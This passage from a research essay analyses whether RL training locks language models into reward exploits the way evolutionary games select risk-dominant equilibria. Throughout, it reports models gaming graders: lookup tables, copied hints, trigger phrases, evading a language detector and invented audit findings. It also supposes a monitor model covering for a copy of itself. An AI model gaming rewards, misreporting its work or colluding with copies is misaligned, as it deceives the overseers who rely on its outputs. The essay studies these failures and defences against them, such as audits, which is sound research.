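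The distinction between motives and skills also makes it harder to predict the effect of an intervention. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, considers removing information about particular training environments from what a model learns. This could make reward-seeking rarer and less effective in those environments, which would lower both w and S. But removing general knowledge about graders could backfire. If strict compliance with automated graders still earned high rewards, the model might no longer connect that habit with automated graders and might apply it when working for people. Puria presents this as a possible scenario rather than the most likely one.

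To test the framework, researchers need models in which they can control these quantities. The post suggests fine-tuning language models so that reward-seeking gives a measurable advantage in some environments and reward-seeking reasoning is common enough for training to find. Researchers could then train on one environment at a time to check whether larger skill gaps make reward-seeking spread faster. Training on several together would show whether a tendency that starts out rarer can still win, as the model predicts. Methods for measuring how training spreads traits, such as those in Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, and in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), could help.

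## Does gradient ascent on a fixed reward have a basin for the exploit?

In the long-task example, a policy could get stuck at the exploit because honest work earned a good reward only with skill, and skill grew only with practice. Now suppose that practice doesn't affect the rewards. Honest work always earns a proxy reward of 1, the exploit always earns 0.7, and a failed attempt earns 0. The policy starts out working honestly 2 per cent of the time, exploiting 20 per cent of the time and failing the rest of the time. There is no other player, so if the exploit has a basin of attraction here, it must come from gradient ascent itself.

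### The exploit's head start

A simple model of the policy has a separate score for each option. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e raised to the score. (In a real language model, the options share parameters, so changing one affects the others.) Gradient ascent on the average reward raises the score of option i at the rate

pᵢ(rᵢ − average reward),

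where pᵢ is the option's probability and rᵢ its reward.

The average reward at the start is 0.16, so the score for honest work rises at a rate of 0.02 × 0.84, or about 0.017, and the score for the exploit rises at 0.20 × 0.54, or 0.108. The reward for honest work is further above the average, but the policy chooses the exploit ten times as often, so the exploit's score rises over six times as fast. The table shows the results of following the exact gradient from this starting point in very small steps.

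| Time | Honest work | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 20% | 78% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 52% | 45% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 92% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 98% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| 360 | 19% | 80% | 0.8% |
| 400 | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |

At first, both honest work and the exploit gain at the expense of failures. Then the exploit starts to gain at the expense of honest work too. By time 100, failures are so rare that the average reward is almost 0.7. The exploit now barely beats that average, while honest work still beats it by 0.3. From then on, honest work gains on the exploit and overtakes it at about time 370. The gain is slow at first because the policy rarely chooses honest work.

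Under the replicator equation, a share's proportional growth rate is rᵢ − average reward, without the factor pᵢ. This rate starts at 0.84 for honest work and 0.54 for the exploit, so honest work gains on the exploit from the start and overtakes it at about time 7.7. Gradient ascent and the replicator equation both end at honest work, but a gradient run stopped at time 200 would give a policy that exploits 98 per cent of the time and appears to have settled.

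### How long the plateau lasts

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this recovery always happens. With exact gradients, the policy approaches the best option from any start that gives it some probability. With a step size of 0.4, the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most

1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best option ever has. In the example c is about 0.011, so the guarantee is roughly 8,600 divided by the number of steps. If all options start out equally likely, the best one gains from the first step and there is no dip.

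For three options, Mei and colleagues also give a condition under which the best option's share can only rise. The ratio of its probability to that of the worst option must reach

(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)),

with the rewards in descending order. In the example this is 7/6, so honest work is safe once it is slightly more common than failure, which happens at about time 100.

Small differences in the starting policy can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and two policies both begin by choosing the worst option 94 per cent of the time. The policy that chooses the best option 5 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent converges quickly. If we swap those two figures, the second-best option's score at first rises more than four times as fast as the best option's, and the policy heads for the second-best option.

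When the better option starts out rare, integrating the equations gives an approximate formula for the wait until it overtakes:

r e f / (6(1 − r)² h²).

Here h, e and f are the starting shares of the better option, the worse option and failure, and r is the worse option's reward when the better one earns 1. The wait grows with the inverse square of both the starting share h and the difference in reward, 1 − r. For the example, the formula gives about 500, which is an overestimate because a starting share of 2 per cent isn't very small. If honest work starts at 0.2 per cent, the wait is about 50,000, and the honest share falls below 0.01 per cent during that time. An actual run updates only on the outputs it samples, and at that share it might never sample an honest one.

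Convergence can be even slower on tasks with many steps. According to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), softmax policy gradient always converges to the best policy, but on some problems it needs exponentially many gradient steps, or more, to make even modest progress. The cause is again that the method becomes very slow when the best action has a probability near zero.

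Common training methods change the length of the wait, and some change where it ends.

- GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales all three rates equally, so the policy takes the same path at a different speed. On the plateau, almost every output earns 0.7 and the standard deviation is small, so the division speeds training up. Honest work overtakes about ten times sooner, after the same dip to 1.1 per cent.
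- An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Mei and colleagues proved that it makes convergence exponentially fast. The policy then ends at a mixture in which each option's share is proportional to e^(reward/T), where T is the size of the bonus. With T = 0.1, that mixture is about 95 per cent honest.
- A penalty for moving away from a reference model also leads to a mixture. Each option's final share is proportional to its share in the reference model times e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference is the starting policy, honest work ends up ahead of the exploit only when β is below about 0.13.

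With a larger penalty, the policy goes on exploiting more often than it works honestly, however long it trains, because the reference model gives the exploit a higher probability and the penalty preserves part of that difference. Training would still lead to the same mixture from any starting policy, so this is not a basin for the exploit either.

### Errors that slow training down

So far the grader has given each option the same reward every time. *Rate or Fate?* applies similar equations to GRPO with a grader that makes random mistakes. Let p be the share of incorrect outputs, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With one correct and one incorrect type of output,

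dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]².

J is again the grader's acceptance rate for correct outputs minus its rate for incorrect ones. A replicator equation would have p(1 − p) without the square. The square comes from the softmax and slows training when either type is rare.

The sign of the equation depends only on J, so for a given nonzero J the same type of output wins from any mixed start. If J is zero, every mixture stays as it is. As long as J stays positive, noise changes how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up ("rate, not fate" in the paper's words). At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

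The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program against its tests, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts. They repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt. The table gives the results after 1,410 updates.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
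|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The researchers acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one. The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, because false acceptances did more harm than false rejections.

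Other experiments with random errors mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark when 40 per cent of the questions had flipped rewards, and reached 75.9 per cent without flips. With 50 per cent flipped, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

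Entirely random rewards are harder for the theory to explain. They make J zero, yet training on them improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the gain came from a side effect of GRPO's cap on updates, from benchmark questions the model had already seen, or from the strength of the model. Whatever the cause, a model's existing behavior can matter more than J.

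### Why a reliable exploit isn't noise

J averages over all incorrect outputs, so it stays constant only if the grader treats them all alike. Suppose a grader accepts 90 per cent of honest solutions and rejects every wrong answer except one trick, which it always accepts. The policy starts with 20 per cent honest solutions, 1 per cent tricks and 79 per cent other failures. The grader then accepts about 1 wrong answer in 80, so J is 0.9 − 1/80, or about 0.89, which is close to the perfect score of 1.

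The trick still earns 1 and honest work earns 0.9. As training removes the other failures, the trick makes up a growing share of the wrong answers. Once the trick is the only failure left, the grader accepts every wrong answer and J is −0.1. Training will therefore end at the trick, even though J looked excellent at the start.

Here the softmax delay temporarily favors the honest strategy. Honest work is now the common option with the slightly lower reward, so it takes over first, and the exploit replaces it at about time 24,000, according to the formula for the wait. A policy could therefore behave honestly for an entire run while still moving toward the exploit. The switch would happen much sooner if the exploit were more common at the start.

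Egashira and colleagues found a similar dependence on starting frequency when they made a grader accept any answer that contained a chosen phrase. They measured how often the model used each phrase before training, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average according to a perfect grader. Among the phrases that went with worse answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones became rarer during training and did no harm. Since the rare phrases always earned the full reward, the model might have learned to use them in a longer run, as in the example with the trick.

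The model can use some trigger phrases without giving up honest work. When the trigger was "Certainly", it learned to start with that word and still got most of the arithmetic right. Accuracy levelled off at about 64 per cent because nearly every answer already earned the full reward. The collapse with "python" happened because the habit that came with that trigger displaced the arithmetic.

A grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues had a grader that accepted approximate answers, and they restricted it to those that erred in one direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the grader pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Another grader, which rejected every correct answer in English, began with an error rate near 100 per cent on correct answers but only delayed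 learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

Exploits that models find by themselves follow the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model judged the outputs and tended to approve stock openings. By the end, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the collapsed policies settled into this behaviour within about 170 steps.

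Not every persistent error is exploitable, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the test suites' errors are tied to particular tasks and come with the suite, unlike random flips. Training on these suites raised the reward by 8.37 points and held-out accuracy by only 0.2, according to Gupta and Joshi, but accepted wrong programs did not come to dominate within 800 steps. A policy can't easily learn a general exploit from gaps that differ from task to task.

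### A tie has two basins

When the exploit and honest work both always pass, the replicator equation would leave the ratio between them unchanged for ever. The softmax policy behaves differently, because the more common option gets the larger push. If a policy produces lookup tables more often than honest programs, the difference between their scores grows in favour of the lookup tables at the rate

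(1 − acceptance rate) × (share of lookup tables − share of honest programs).

If honest programs are more common, the sign reverses and they gain instead. Each option therefore has its own basin, and the border is where the two are equally common. *Rate or Fate?* reaches the same conclusion about several kinds of correct solution, where the one that starts out most common crowds out the others. That result also applies to an exploit that always passes, because the update doesn't distinguish it from a correct solution.

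The exploit's spread can stall long before it has replaced the honest solutions. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that GRPO's updates shrink towards zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. If 98 per cent of outputs pass, 72 per cent of groups of 16 contain only passes and so produce no update. The mix of exploits and honest solutions then hardly changes.

The two-term condition from Moya and colleagues for hacks to gain on correct answers also applies when options share parameters. They divide outputs into correct answers (G), hacks (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which changing the parameters most quickly raises the logarithm of the group's probability. With q for the hacked share of accepted outputs, hacks gain when

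(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term, called leakage, can favour either side. The second, hack bias, can only favour hacks.

For a softmax policy with a separate score for each group, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so hacks gain when q is above one half, the same border as before. Shared parameters can move the border.

Moya and colleagues showed this with a small policy that chooses among answers described by four numerical features. In their main set-up, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4q, which puts the border at a hacked share of 25 per cent. The grader accepted two thirds of the answers at the start. When 10 per cent of the accepted answers were hacks, correctness and reward rose together. At 30 per cent, correctness rose for a while and then fell. At 50 per cent, correctness fell throughout, although the reward kept rising.

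The border also depends on the features of the rejected answers. Training pushes the policy away from these answers, so the push favours hacks if they resemble correct answers more than they resemble hacks. Moya and colleagues kept the hacked share at 30 per cent and changed only the rejected answers' features. After one change, the same formula puts the initial border at 75 per cent, and correctness rose throughout the plotted range. After another, the formula implies that hacks gain at any share, and correctness began to fall early on.

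Risk dominance plays no part in these outcomes, and in the simplest softmax model the two basins are the same size.

With fixed rewards and a separate score for each option, there are two basins only when the exploit and honest work earn the same. If the exploit earns more, training ends at the exploit from any starting policy that includes it, perhaps after a long honest period. If honest work earns more, as the conjecture requires, the exploit has no basin and can only delay convergence to honest work. That delay can outlast the training run, and a developer who looks only at the final policy couldn't tell whether training had settled on the exploit or was only delayed there.

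### Breaking the tie with audits

The tie is also hard to detect from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues imagine two worlds with the same grader and the same starting policy, where the answers that are correct in one world are hacks in the other, and vice versa. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so two runs with the same random choices are identical at every step. Any method that uses only the training record must label the same accepted answer the same way in both worlds, so the label is wrong in one of them.

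The same argument rules out a guaranteed fix based on the record alone, since an update that removes hacks in one world removes correct answers in the other. This includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which limits how much the policy changes but doesn't identify which changes are good. The result concerns guarantees, so a monitor with some knowledge of the task can still succeed, for example by reading a three-entry lookup table and seeing that it doesn't find primes.

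Audits provide this missing knowledge. In Moya and colleagues' method, an auditor labels some of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect. The training system uses these labels to estimate the parameter change that would most reduce the probability of hacks. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate and adds the rest to the normal update. Since acceptance keeps growing at the same rate, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

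The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing every digit with a pair of digits, so a correct answer had twelve digits. The grader checked only the last two digits. Every prompt also included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five random seeds.

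| | Correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted answer | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of answers by the end, so performance looked almost perfect when judged by the reward alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler correction that doesn't protect the acceptance rate ended with slightly higher accuracy than the full method, 98.4 per cent with full audits, but the full method improved faster. On a separate set of prompts, the full method reached 85 per cent after five rounds, compared with 66 per cent for the simpler one.

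The runs without audits are consistent with a basin for the exploit, but they don't show where its border is. Hacks made up 56 per cent of accepted answers at the start of these runs, which ended in hacking. A second set of runs, with a different fine-tuning mixture, started at 61 per cent and also ended in hacking. Starting the same model with mostly honest accepted answers would show whether it stays honest.

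An audit breaks the tie because an exploit that the auditor catches gets less reward than a correct answer. Egashira and colleagues did something similar by using a perfect grader for some of the training steps. When they used it at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The collapse with "python" still happened at that rate, only a little more slowly, and preventing it took the perfect grader at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

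## Is a training run a population matched at random?

The prediction that a population will settle on the safer equilibrium depends on who meets whom. The mutation-counting model assumes that every player is equally likely to meet every other. Economists have changed this matching while keeping the payoffs the same, and doing so can change which equilibrium the population settles on and how quickly.

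### Lucky pairs and close neighbours

When the 20 players met in random pairs and copied the top earner, the population settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) obtained this result in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* for players who compare the average payoffs that the two strategies have actually earned.

In a population of 20 hare hunters, two who mutate to stag are again enough to start the shift to stag. Random pairing gives them a 1 in 19 chance of meeting each other, and if they do, stag averages more than hare. If everybody played everybody, stag would average about −1.7 and hare about 1.2, so the mutants would switch back to hare.

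Leaving stag takes at least three mutations, because two hare hunters earn at most 3 each while the stag hunters still average 3.3. With 200 players, two mutations are still enough to leave hare, but leaving stag takes 29. The process favors stag because a few stag hunters can happen to be matched with each other, and uniform matching averages that luck away. Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that their process converges relatively fast.

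Ellison's 1993 paper changed the matching in the other direction, by letting players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 20 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two alongside. For a hunter with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour, hare has the higher expected payoff because it is risk-dominant. If one hunter in an all-stag circle mutates to hare and a neighbour revises before the mutant does, the neighbour switches to hare too. Each of them now has a hare neighbour, so neither switches back, and hare spreads around the circle.

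Leaving hare would take at least ten mutations, because two adjacent hare hunters never switch. In a circle of 200, one mutation can still be enough to leave stag, whereas uniform matching requires 50. Even a large population therefore reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium quickly.

The payoff table alone isn't enough to predict where a population ends up. To apply the theory to training, we also need to know what the members of the population are, whom they meet and what they compare.

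### A group of outputs

The population could be the set of outputs that a policy produces. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training as a loop that runs many instances of a model, carries those with rewarded actions into the next round and drops the rest. Deployment can select similarly, as when a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. In both cases, an instance's own action determines whether it stays. The paper summarises selection by how often each action earns a reward in each situation, which does not include what other instances do.

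GRPO compares each output with the rest of its group, so the other instances affect how far an output's reward is from the group mean. Suppose honest work earns 1 and the exploit earns 0.7. In a group with one honest output and seven exploits, the honest output is 0.26 above the mean and each exploit is 0.04 below it. With seven honest outputs and one exploit, each honest output is still above the mean, by 0.04, and the exploit is 0.26 below it.

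The exploit's advantage depends on the rest of the group, and it would be positive if the others were failures. But honest work beats the exploit by 0.3 in every group, so the group mean is only a baseline and can't reverse their order the way a partner's choice can in the stag hunt. There, hunting stag is 1 better than hunting hare if the partner hunts stag, but 3 worse if the partner hunts hare.

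All the outputs in a GRPO group face the same grader, but graders can differ between prompts. With the payoffs from the grader table, honest work beats the exploit by 0.3 under a faithful grader and loses to it by 0.6 under an unfaithful one. If a group contains only honest work and exploits, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of this gap and leaves only its sign.

Each such group then counts as one vote. GRPO moves the policy towards honest work when more than half of the graders are faithful, but honest work has the higher average reward only when more than two thirds are. At 60 per cent, GRPO therefore favours honest work even though the exploit has the higher average reward, 0.7 to 0.64.

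The votes can also favour an exploit with a lower average reward. Suppose honest work always earns 0.95, while a trick earns 1 on 60 per cent of prompts and 0.2 on the rest. The trick averages 0.68 but wins most of the votes, so a policy that can't tell the prompts apart moves towards it. This meets the conjecture's condition that honest work would have earned more. However, the trick is riskier and would lose a comparison at even odds. Failures in the group weaken the effect, because the standard deviation then depends less on the gap between the trick and honest work.

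### Tasks and graders drawn at random

Another candidate is the collection of tasks and graders. Each episode draws from it at random, much as a hunter meets a random partner.

But when hunters switch to hare, the next hunter is more likely to meet a hare hunter. A policy that exploits more often doesn't change the collection of tasks, so it still faces a gamble with fixed odds, as it did with a single grader.

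Some training systems do adjust the mix of tasks, for instance by dropping a prompt once every output passes. As an exploit spreads, these systems drop the leaky tasks on which it always works, along with easy tasks that the policy solves honestly. The mix then depends on the policy, but a dropped task no longer rewards anything, so dropping it doesn't create the hunters' feedback, in which one hunter's choice of hare makes hare the better choice for others.

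### When a policy does meet itself

Self-play is an exception. Suppose a single policy trains on the running example against a copy of itself, and the update reinforces each copy's choice according to that copy's own payoff. Both copies hunt stag with the same probability x, so training raises x only when x is above 0.75, and there are two basins again, as there were for the hunters. If the update instead reinforces both copies' choices according to their average payoff, the border between the basins falls to 0.125, as it did when the hunters split their earnings. Risk dominance can therefore matter for a single policy if its environment is a stag hunt and its copies have separate rewards.

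A judge that shares weights with the policy is a less clear case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, and those actions may come from several transcripts. If a model gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the checking counts as a different episode.

The post applies this distinction to whether a monitor would cover for a copy of itself. A model that seeks reward only on the current episode probably would not, because hiding the copy's misbehaviour would not increase its reward and could reduce it. A model that seeks influence in future deployments might stay silent, since reporting the copy could lead developers to withdraw the model altogether. These cases are idealised, but they show that sharing weights does not by itself give a judge and a policy a common interest.

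*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) tested an extreme version in which the model judged its own answers without any criteria. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, answered prompts mostly about itself and rated each answer from 0 to 9. GRPO then trained it for 600 steps, using those ratings as rewards. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number.

Zhong did 60 training runs. In half of them, the model was told in the question that it could use the reward to shape itself, and in the other half it was just asked for a grade. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as a complete draft worth full marks.

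Because the judge and the policy share weights, training that changes the answers can also change which answers the judge scores highly, so small early differences could grow. But a fixed judge could produce some of the same variety if it gave many different answers a 9. Zhong describes the work as a toy project in which most design choices went untested.

Another kind of judge compares two outputs. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing two investigations of the same target was more robust.

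If both outputs come from the current policy, each one has a real opponent. Let w be the probability that honest work beats the exploit, let x be the share of honest outputs, and let two outputs of the same kind each win half the time. Honest work then wins with probability x/2 + (1 − x)w, and the exploit wins with probability x(1 − w) + (1 − x)/2. The first minus the second is

w − 1/2,

whatever the value of x. Comparing outputs in pairs therefore creates no basins when there are only two strategies. (With three or more, the strategies can beat one another in a cycle.) Rosu and Wang's best set-up compared each investigation with a reference. A reference that stays the same during training is a yardstick, like a group mean.

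### The Price equation

Part of evolutionary theory applies to training without requiring outputs to interact. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average value of a trait changes under selection. Soubki and colleagues derive it for a model's outputs.

Give each output a score s for some trait, such as how many comments a program contains. The trait level T is the average score under the current policy. After an update, let ω be the output's new probability divided by its old one, and let s′ be its new score. Writing E for an average under the old policy, the new trait level is E[ωs′], so the change is

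ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s] = (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ω(s′ − s)].

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. That makes the term in brackets the covariance of ω and s, and therefore

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω(s′ − s)].

The first term, selection, is positive when the outputs that become more probable tend to have more of the trait. The second, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same output. A program has the same number of comments whichever version of the policy wrote it, so the second term is zero for such a trait.

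Suppose 30 per cent of a policy's programs are honest solutions, 10 per cent are lookup tables and 60 per cent are failures, and an update changes these shares to 36, 12 and 52 per cent. Comments appear in 80 per cent of the honest solutions, 20 per cent of the lookup tables and 30 per cent of the failures. If the update treats programs of the same kind alike, the share of programs with comments rises from 44 to 46.8 per cent, even though the grader ignores comments. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

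The replicator equation is a special case of the Price equation. Suppose there are two strategies, honest work scored as 1 and the exploit scored as 0, and the relative growth rate of each output's probability is proportional to its reward minus the average reward. If x is the probability of honest work, the covariance is proportional to x(1 − x) times the difference in reward between the two strategies. This holds whether or not that difference depends on x, so a training run can follow the Price equation without being a game.

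The equation is also an identity that holds for any update, and calculating the covariance requires the policy that the update produced. So Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for changes after they occur, not to forecast them.

The researchers illustrated selection with a simulated policy that chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. They kept the rewards the same in every setting but varied whether a trait was more common among good answers or bad ones. The trait became more frequent in the first case and less frequent in the second, although it never affected the reward.

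Transmission can work against selection. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on school mathematics. They tracked features found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activations into more interpretable parts. One feature initially correlated with correct answers, yet its average level fell over the first three updates in all three runs. Selection alone would have raised it by about 0.1, but the feature's response to the same text fell by about 0.15. The hunters' model has no equivalent of this change in response, because a stag hunter's offspring always hunt stag.

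### Hints that are usually right

Soubki and colleagues also tested whether a shortcut could spread under a reward that depended only on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in the control runs, each prompt included a hint like "My guess is B", which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used eight responses to each of 16 new questions. They ran each condition with three seeds.

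Each model's reliance on hints was measured on 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested another wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

The two middle columns of the table are simple calculations of what each rule would earn without any arithmetic.

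| Training hints that were right | Reward for always following the hint | Reward for choosing another option at random | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Near zero |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Near total |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Near total |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Near total |

The control group also ended near zero. All conditions used the same underlying questions within each seed, so the reliability of the hints explains the difference. The change in the models' reliance on hints matched the sum of the Price estimates to within 0.033 in every condition.

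Following hints looks like hunting hare, because it avoids the difficult part of the task. But the result supports the conjecture only if doing the arithmetic would have earned more than following the hint. A model that mastered the arithmetic would earn 1 in every condition, but this model was tiny and its responses were limited to 16 tokens, which left almost no room for working. The experiment measured the influence of hints but not how accurate the model could have become at the arithmetic.

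If the model could have answered only 40 per cent of the questions by itself, following a hint that was right half the time earned more reward. Ordinary selection would then explain the change between 25 and 50 per cent. If the model could have learned to answer 95 per cent, following the hints would be a trap like the one in the long-task example, where a policy that avoids difficult work never gets the practice it needs. The control runs can help distinguish these cases, because the trap becomes plausible wherever a model trained without hints is more accurate than the hints that another copy learned to follow.

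Even then, risk dominance would not be the natural explanation. Following a hint is also a gamble, since it earns a reward of 1 or 0 like any other answer. It is attractive because it needs no skill and works equally well on every question.

### Strategies that work everywhere

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published trait selection decomposition, a framework that concerns this second advantage. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements, so that developers can address the causes of misaligned traits. They verified the framework in experiments on different training pipelines and models.

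It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar reason to expect simple, general goals: training can reinforce a widely applicable pattern of thought in more situations.

Suppose a fixed budget of 1,000 training updates is divided equally among several environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets practice only there, while a general strategy gets practice everywhere. With one environment, both can get 1,000 updates. With 100, each local habit gets 10, and the general strategy still gets 1,000 if what the policy learns in one environment transfers fully to the others. The "Physics of RL" model also links variety to reward-seeking.

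A strategy that works everywhere resembles hare, which earns about the same whatever the partner does. The resemblance is close when the policy can't tell two equally common environments apart. Suppose a general strategy earns 0.7 in both, while a strategy specialised for either one earns 1 there and 0 in the other. The general strategy then averages 0.7 and each specialised strategy averages 0.5. Hare is risk-dominant by the same comparison, because it earns more on average when the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

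The ranking changes if one environment makes up 90 per cent of training, because its specialised strategy then averages 0.9. It also changes if the policy can tell the environments apart, because it can use the right specialised strategy in each and earn 1. The training mix and what the policy can observe determine which strategy earns more, and neither appears in the definition of risk dominance.

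A general strategy doesn't have to be safe, either. Suppose reasoning about the grader succeeds 70 per cent of the time in every environment, while a well-practised local habit always succeeds in its own. The local habit is safer and earns more reward wherever it applies, but the general strategy can still take over if the policy gets too little practice at each habit. Longer training could change that outcome by giving the local habits time to develop, but it wouldn't change the prediction from risk dominance, which depends only on the payoffs.

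Bet-hedging is a biological mechanism that favours the safe option without a second player. Suppose a whole population faces the same conditions in each generation, and each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff. A type's payoffs then multiply across generations, so a single very bad generation can undo many good ones.

If 80 per cent of the graders in the earlier grader table are faithful and each generation faces one grader, the exploit is multiplied by 0.7 every generation. Honest work is multiplied by 1 when the grader is faithful and by 0.1 otherwise, which is equivalent to a constant factor of about 0.63. The exploit therefore wins, although honest work has the higher average payoff, 0.82.

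Ordinary policy gradient adds up the effects of rewards instead of multiplying them, so the behaviour with the higher average reward wins, which here is honest work. With those payoffs, more than 67 per cent of graders must be faithful for honest work to win under policy gradient, and more than 50 per cent under GRPO when groups contain no failures. The threshold would be about 85 per cent in a training loop that copied instances in proportion to their reward, with one grader per round.

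## What takes the place of mutation in training?

The mutation-counting model also assumes that mutations are equally likely in every state, independent between players and able to lead to any strategy. A policy in training has no separate source of mutations. It tries strategies only by sampling them, and sampling doesn't satisfy any of these three assumptions.

### Exploration that dries up

Suppose all 20 hunters hunt hare, and each tries stag with probability ε = 0.01 in each period. At least one of them tries stag in about 18 per cent of periods, and this figure is the same after a million periods as after ten. In training, the chance of trying honest work is instead the probability the policy currently assigns to it, which falls as the policy shifts toward the exploit.

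| Honest share | Groups of 16 with no honest output | Average number of groups until the first honest output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 1 |
| 2% | 72% | 3.6 |
| 0.2% | 97% | 32 |
| 0.02% | 99.7% | 313 |

A policy that works honestly almost all the time has the same difficulty finding an exploit.

*Rate or Fate?* compares the randomness of sampling to genetic drift, the chance changes in a gene's frequency in a small population. In groups of 16 samples, the honest share has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points when the policy is honest half the time, but only 3.5 points when it is honest 2 per cent of the time and 1.1 points at 0.2 per cent. The noise therefore shrinks as the policy nears all honest or all exploit, where the theory depends on mutations continuing to arrive.

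A strategy with no initial probability never appears. *Rate or Fate?* calls this a support barrier. Cabrales (2000), in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, notes that the replicator equation has the same property, because nobody can imitate a strategy that nobody uses. He therefore adds newcomers who choose at random. A softmax policy never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion has the same effect in a training run. Training on some prompts can lower the barrier by making a behaviour more likely on others. For example, a policy that learns to check its programs on easy tasks may start checking them on hard ones.

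### One update, many outputs

That kind of spillover also breaks the assumption of independence. In the running example, leaving hare is rarer than leaving stag only because leaving hare takes 15 independent mutations and leaving stag takes five. Outputs from one policy share parameters, so a single update can change how it handles tests in every coding task. If one event with a probability of 0.01 could switch all 20 hunters at once, leaving hare would be as likely as leaving stag.

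Milder correlation also weakens the prediction. *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Time-Varying Mutation Rates in Coordination Games* extends the model of Mailath and colleagues by letting mutation rates fluctuate. Fluctuations that differ between players don't affect which equilibrium the population settles on, but those that all players share bias selection against the risk-dominant equilibrium and can prevent the theory from selecting a single equilibrium.

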